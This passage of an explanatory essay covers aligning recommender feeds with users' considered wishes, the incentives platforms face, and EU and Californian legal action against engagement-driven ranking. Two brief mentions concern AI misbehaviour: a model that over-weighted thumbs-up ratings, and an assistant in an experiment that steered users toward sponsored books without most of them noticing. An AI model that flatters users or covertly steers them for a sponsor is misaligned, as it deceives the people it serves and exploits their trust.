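Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict less destructive, not to eliminate it or make people agree. Piccardi and colleagues note that their ranking affected Democrats and Republicans alike, and that the attitudes it targets threaten democracy whichever party expresses them. These are good answers to the charge of favouring one party, but weaker answers to someone whose politics lie outside both parties, or who thinks a particular injustice calls for anger.

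Letting users set the weights, as Kolluri and colleagues do, avoids imposing anyone's values on them. It works well for qualities that mainly affect the user, such as humour or calm, but less well for reducing polarization, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Few users would choose a slightly worse feed in order to dislike their political opponents a little less. In the Twitter audit, people mostly asked to hear less from those opponents.

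A platform that chooses on users' behalf takes on a power that could easily be misused. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a company or a government could use the same method to force its values on a population. They don't claim to know how platforms, communities and users should divide control.

Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. Because the feeds will be optional, the objection about imposed values largely doesn't apply, but the people who choose a bridging feed may well be the ones who need it least.

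## Incentives, law and the case for outside work

People who choose a less hostile feed are probably not the ones who most need it, so a platform would have to change the default feed to help those who do. In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon asked why companies had not already done this and how much outsiders could speed it up. They wrote for effective altruists, people who try to work out where their time and money will do the most good.

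### The argument of 2019

If people would prefer a feed that served their considered wishes, a company ought to be able to profit by building one. Vendrov and Nixon see three possible reasons why none had:

- Aligned recommenders aren't worth much commercially.
- Aligning a recommender is very difficult and expensive.
- The solution is a public good. Everyone could use it, so each company would rather let somebody else pay for the research.

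They reject the first reason and accept the other two. Their precedent is AlexNet, the neural network that popularised deep learning for image recognition. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested heavily once the method had worked. They likewise expect companies to adopt aligned recommenders as soon as somebody shows they are practical and profitable.

If so, aligned recommenders will come even without outside work, which can only make them come sooner. Vendrov and Nixon guess that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring the turning point three years closer. In their most optimistic case, a single good paper would bring it five years closer, and in their most pessimistic case, extra work would change nothing. They also give a 30% chance that their picture is wrong in a way that dramatically undermines the analysis.

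The essay's other main claim is that lessons from this work would apply to more capable AI. Recommenders already face attacks from intelligence agencies and marketers, and their many users supply plenty of feedback of varying quality. Researchers could therefore test ideas at a realistic scale and quickly learn which fail.

So far, recommender systems have gained more from the development of language models than they have contributed to it. Language models made plain-language controls and content ranking practical, though nobody developed the models to improve feeds. And OpenAI gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in 2025, despite what had already happened with feeds.

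### What 1% is worth

The essay's estimate of the harm starts with time. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. Those figures add up to about 2.14 billion, and Vendrov and Nixon use 2.4 billion as a round estimate. Dividing by the 24 hours in a day gives the number of people using a recommender at an average moment:

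$$\frac{2.4\ \text{billion hours a day}}{24\ \text{hours}} = 100\ \text{million people}.$$

Over a year, that comes to 100 million user-years. The essay assumes that this time is 1% worse than it would be with aligned recommenders, a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year. One QALY is a year of life in full health. For someone who uses a feed for an hour a day, a 1% loss is like losing 3.65 hours a year.

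The result is proportional to the 1%, which is a guess.

| Loss of well-being during use | QALYs lost each year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 10 million |
| 100% | 100 million |

Vendrov and Nixon say the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower, a range that covers the whole table. The last row would mean that every hour on these sites was worth nothing to the user, so it is plausible only if much of the harm affects people's lives outside the time they spend on the sites.

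If people's well-being on a scale from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.06 SD improvement after people left Facebook in 2020 would be 0.12 points, or 1.2% of the scale. That improvement would apply to the whole day, so for someone who had used the site for an hour a day, it would be worth nearly 30 times as much as a 1% improvement limited to that hour. But leaving Facebook is very different from getting a better feed, and nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

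The hours have also grown. Kuaishou's 400 million daily users, at two hours each, add up to 800 million hours a day, a third of the essay's total. This growth matters much less than the uncertainty about the 1%.

The estimate for more capable AI is even less certain. The essay takes a figure of 3 billion QALYs a year for the whole problem of AI risk from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and multiplies it by a guessed risk reduction of 0.01% to 0.1% from doubling the effort on recommenders. The result is between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, about as much as the direct benefit. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

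### Was there a problem to fix?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the essay offered hardly any evidence of harm. Of the four sources it linked to, two were news articles, one was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones reducing people's cognitive capacity, an effect he thought could just as easily be due to email. Shah wasn't convinced that recommenders were harmless either, but he argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt, so its expected benefit was small.

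Vendrov conceded that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", and the essay has included a note saying so since October 2021. He replied that the main argument didn't depend on that evidence, because training on people's considered judgments, taking instructions in plain language and letting researchers study the systems would be valuable even if feeds did no particular harm.

Shah then described how each of these could go wrong. A company might collect too few considered judgments and train a model that rewards posts encouraging suicide. Users might reject all their "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the service. They might use a language interface to look for proof that their opponents are terrible.

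Later evidence supports some of these worries. In the Twitter audit, the feed built from people's stated wishes removed mostly their opponents' tweets. But when YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time fell at first and then rose above its earlier level. The clearest example of a good intention going wrong is an experiment Shah didn't mention, in which hiding toxic posts left people more anxious and depressed.

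To illustrate his argument with the essay's numbers, suppose a change to every feed will either raise or lower well-being during use by 1%.

| What the company knows | Expected gain in QALYs a year |
|---|---|
| Even odds that the change helps | 0 |
| A 60% chance that it helps | 200,000 |
| Even odds, but a reliable test before launch | 500,000 |

With a reliable test, the company can launch the change only if it helps, so it gains 1 million QALYs half the time and loses nothing otherwise. It doesn't need to know beforehand what is wrong with the feed. Shah's objection is therefore strongest where nobody can measure well-being. Companies mostly still can't, because a typical ranking experiment can't detect a change in well-being. This makes better measurement more valuable than another idea for what to rank by.

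### How the work could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon named three risks in their own proposal. The first is dual use, since a company that can reduce anger can also increase it. Piccardi and colleagues have since done both with the same classifier, in an experiment on volunteers. The second is that a system that knows people's long-term goals could become deeply embedded in their lives. The third is that an organisation could use finer control over a feed to bury criticism of itself.

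A partially aligned feed risks improving on one measure while getting worse in a way that is harder to notice. The essay's example is a system that suppresses justified anger, such as the anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. The filter for excessive pessimism in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could make this kind of mistake.

The third risk is false confidence. If the AI systems people use most seem caring and reliable, people may hand more decisions to AI, even though the methods that made feeds trustworthy might fail on more capable systems. Nobody has tested this directly. But in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most participants didn't notice that an assistant was steering them to sponsored books, so people's trust can be a poor guide to whether a system deserves it.

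### What companies did next

Companies have adopted versions of several of the essay's proposals.

| Proposal in 2019 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Let people describe long-term goals in ordinary language | Meta's apps, X and YouTube accept requests in plain language, mostly about topics |
| Send a monthly summary of how people spent their time and let them choose a better division | Instagram and TikTok let people turn topics up or down, but the monthly summary doesn't seem to have caught on |
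| Learn from better feedback than clicks | At least five large platforms train models on survey answers |
| Filter out posts that predictably make people angry | X says it cut ragebait by changing the influence of predicted replies, but outsiders ran the main published experiments on filtering by content |

Legal pressure may have prompted some of this, but it is hard to say how much. YouTube described its survey model in 2019, before any of the legal cases below. Most of the plain-language controls arrived in 2025 and 2026, when Meta was facing lawsuits from most American states.

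Companies seem most willing to adopt ideas that don't reduce engagement. Facebook's survey model for Reels raised engagement, and with the topic controls, the ordinary ranking still applies to everything the user hasn't mentioned. Companies have neglected ways to learn whether people are better off, such as asking users about a long session the next day or tracking their well-being for months.

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full time on aligning recommenders, compared with thousands working on recommenders overall. They thought another 100 or so people would probably solve a large part of the problem within a few years. That now looks too optimistic. The plain-language controls depended on language models, whose development a small research field could hardly have sped up, and the remaining problems are partly about what companies want.

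A head count is also a misleading guide to where outside work is useful. An outsider who builds a slightly better model of survey answers is competing with well-paid company teams that have far more data. But a company has little reason to publish evidence that its feed makes people unhappy, or to let outsiders check whether its "not interested" button works. Much of what is known about how ranking affects people comes from work done outside the companies, including the Twitter audit, the seven-week experiment on X and the browser-extension experiments.

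Someone who joins a company can change a feed that a billion people use, but commenters on the essay warned that people who join to improve users' lives may gradually adopt the company's measures of success. They also asked whether a newcomer would merely replace someone who understood the problem just as well.

### Minutes now or users later

Several commenters thought incentives were a bigger obstacle than missing research. One pointed out that Facebook could already build a switch to turn off inflammatory political news. Vendrov replied that 99% of users never touch such switches, so adding one wouldn't change any metric product managers are judged by. He believed most companies would optimise for a robust measure of value to the user if they had one, even if doing so somewhat reduced short-term growth.

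Whether that would be profitable depends on how the company earns its money. Suppose it can choose between a feed that people use compulsively and a calmer one that they use less but take longer to abandon.

| Feed | Hours a month | Users who stay each month | Total hours per user | Total months per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive | 40 | 95% | 800 | 20 |
| Calmer, much better retention | 30 | 97% | 1,000 | 33 |
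| Calmer, slightly better retention | 30 | 96% | 750 | 25 |

In a one-month test, users spend 25% less time on the calmer feed, and a company that considers only this result will reject it. A company whose advertising revenue is proportional to hours spent should prefer the calmer feed if more than 96.25% of users stay each month. A company that charges a flat monthly fee should prefer it in both cases.

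A Netflix engineer made the same point in a comment under the essay, arguing that Netflix has a financial reason to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing, so it should serve people well as long as they pay for what they want. He also asked what it would mean if recommendations based on stated preferences led more people to cancel. They might have learned that they didn't really want documentaries, or they might have finished the few they wanted and left satisfied.

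Retention is a better guide to welfare than time spent, but people also keep a service out of habit, because their friends use it, or because they forget to cancel. They also may not reward a service for having a better recommender. Another commenter recalled that Netflix once focused on predicting how highly people would rate films, which greatly helped him find good ones. Few people seemed to notice the benefit, and Netflix later moved to other measures.

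### Whether competition helps

Competition helps users if they choose their apps after reflection. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a visit is worth 5 to the user if the content has no impulsive pull, and a platform without rivals does best by adding pull until the visit is worth nothing. If a rival offers visits worth 3, the first platform must match it, which shortens its sessions from ten items to seven. If each platform keeps improving on the other's offer, sessions shrink to five items and a visit is worth 5 to the user.

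Friends weaken this effect. If the user's friends are only on the first platform, and being in touch with them adds 4 to the value of each visit, the feed there needs to be worth only 1 to keep the user from switching to a perfect rival. Sessions would then be nine items long, almost as long as with no rival.

If people open apps on impulse, competition can do harm, because the most compulsive app wins. Vendrov suggested that a monopoly might even be better for users, since platforms compete for people's time in a race to the bottom. A commenter saw the opposite problem, that each platform has a monopoly over its own content and so faces no pressure to improve. Both can be right, because platforms compete fiercely for users' time but face little competition in providing access to their friends' posts.

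A toy simulation offers some support for competition. In it, a small society generally did better with competing recommenders than with engagement maximisers or no recommendations. Its creators call it a first step, and it can't show which kind of competition real platforms face. But it suggests that rules that make switching easier, for example by letting people see friends' posts from another app, might improve feeds without anyone having to define welfare.

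### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them, as Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) explains. They must also disclose the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one option that isn't based on a profile of the user. The Act doesn't prescribe what a recommender should optimise for.

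The European Commission, which enforces the Act, opened a formal investigation of TikTok in February 2024. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess properly how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender could harm users. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The changes it suggested included phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

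In November 2026, the Commission went further and challenged the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials knew of no regulator that had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before. The officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

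According to Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Viewing time currently outweighs a tap on "not interested", it says. If a user asked for less distressing news and then lingered on a war report, the time spent on the report would count for more than the request.

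Dropping viewing time from ranking may achieve less than the Commission hopes. Time spent in Kuaishou's app rose almost as much when its reward mixed many reactions as when the reward depended mainly on playing time. This comparison is rough, because the mixed reward may also have counted viewing. But a feed that ignored viewing time could still rank by likes and comments, and ranking by comments can reward arguments.

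Relying on what users say they want could also conflict with the Commission's aim, because a person with an eating disorder may ask for more dieting videos. The suggested changes leave open whether TikTok should follow such a request or limit repetition.

The findings are provisional and TikTok disputes them. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) lists them as the fourth set in the same investigation, after findings on researchers' access to data, addictive design and the protection of minors. A fifth part of the investigation, on advertising, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

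If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The case also shows what outsiders can find out. Officials told Martin that they analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and didn't need the exact algorithm. But they had legal powers to obtain TikTok's internal documents, and they spent two and a half years building their methods, which most academic teams couldn't do.

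### Testing safety on people who don't know

An internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, found that the company had withheld a safety change from a comparison group of about 10% of its users. The change was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. Before his death, his feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide.

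Using a comparison group can be justified. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues needed one to learn that their well-meant filter did harm, but they used a few hundred volunteers. TikTok has more than a billion users, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, so a 10% comparison group would include over 100 million people, far more than needed to detect an effect that matters. If the law requires platforms to test their algorithms regularly, it will also have to specify how many people a company may leave unprotected, for how long, and what it must tell them.

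### American settlements and state laws

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every American state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). Under the settlement, Facebook and Instagram will limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and restrict their use at night. Teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default. The settlement doesn't establish whether Meta's feeds caused the harm the states alleged.

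Part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting the same measures and making matching payments, and neither has joined, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. The condition reflects the fact that platforms compete for users' time. If only Meta limits teenagers to two hours, some will spend the third hour on TikTok, so Meta loses revenue and the teenagers gain little. A law that binds every platform removes that disadvantage.

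California's Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bars platforms from giving children under 16 an "addictive feed" or autoplay starting January 1, 2027. A violation could cost up to $50,000 per affected child, according to Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law*.

Google, Meta and TikTok sued on November 4 to block California's youth social media law. They argue that choosing which posts to show is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that federal law shields them from liability for what users post. Meta argues in its complaint that the state can't "override Meta's editorial judgments", as *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes the law, mainly because platforms would have to collect more information to check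 people's ages. No court had ruled on the challenges by November 6.

European regulators and Californian lawmakers see the problem differently. According to IBTimes UK, California defines an addictive feed as one that uses information about a user or their device to recommend or prioritise user-generated content. Unless the statute makes an exception, that definition would make a feed trained on what a 14-year-old says is worth her time as illegal as one trained on her viewing time. The European Commission, by contrast, is asking TikTok for more personalisation based on what users say is worth their time.

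| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Treatment of a feed that ranks by users' stated wishes |
|---|---|---|
| EU case on TikTok's feed | Preliminary findings | Encourages it |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Allows it |
| California's AB 1709 | Due on January 1, 2027; companies are suing | Appears to ban it for under-16s |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Agreed | Allows it, but limits time and offers an unranked feed |

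California's rule is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the feed is personalised. It also doesn't rely on the company's own account of what its users want. But it gives up the benefits of good personalisation, and an unranked feed isn't clearly better for people. In the 2020 experiment at Meta, chronological feeds showed people more content from untrustworthy sources.

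The proposed KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children (Martin). The word "solely" could make this rule very weak, because a company could comply by adding one predicted survey answer to the ranking score with a weight of 0.001, which would change almost nothing. A stronger rule would require the company to show that children's stated wishes change what they see. Outsiders could check this with pairs of test accounts.

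### Generated feeds and assistants

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with feeds of people's posts in mind. California's reported definition covers "user-generated content", which presumably includes a video someone made with a prompt and shared on Vibes. The definition may not cover a video Meta's model made by itself for a single viewer, since no user generated it. The ban on autoplay might still apply, and the state's attorney general can add further features by regulation.

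A similar gap could arise in Europe. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and an app that produced all its own videos might not meet that definition. But if a large platform added generated videos to an existing feed, it would be hard to argue that its duty to assess risks didn't cover those videos.

Chat assistants fit these rules least well. An assistant that recommends running shoes isn't ranking users' posts, and its answer goes to one person. A 14-year-old in California whose apps can no longer personalise her feed could still ask an assistant what to watch next. Other laws apply to assistants, including the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. But an assistant can steer someone towards slightly worse shoes without causing harm on that scale.
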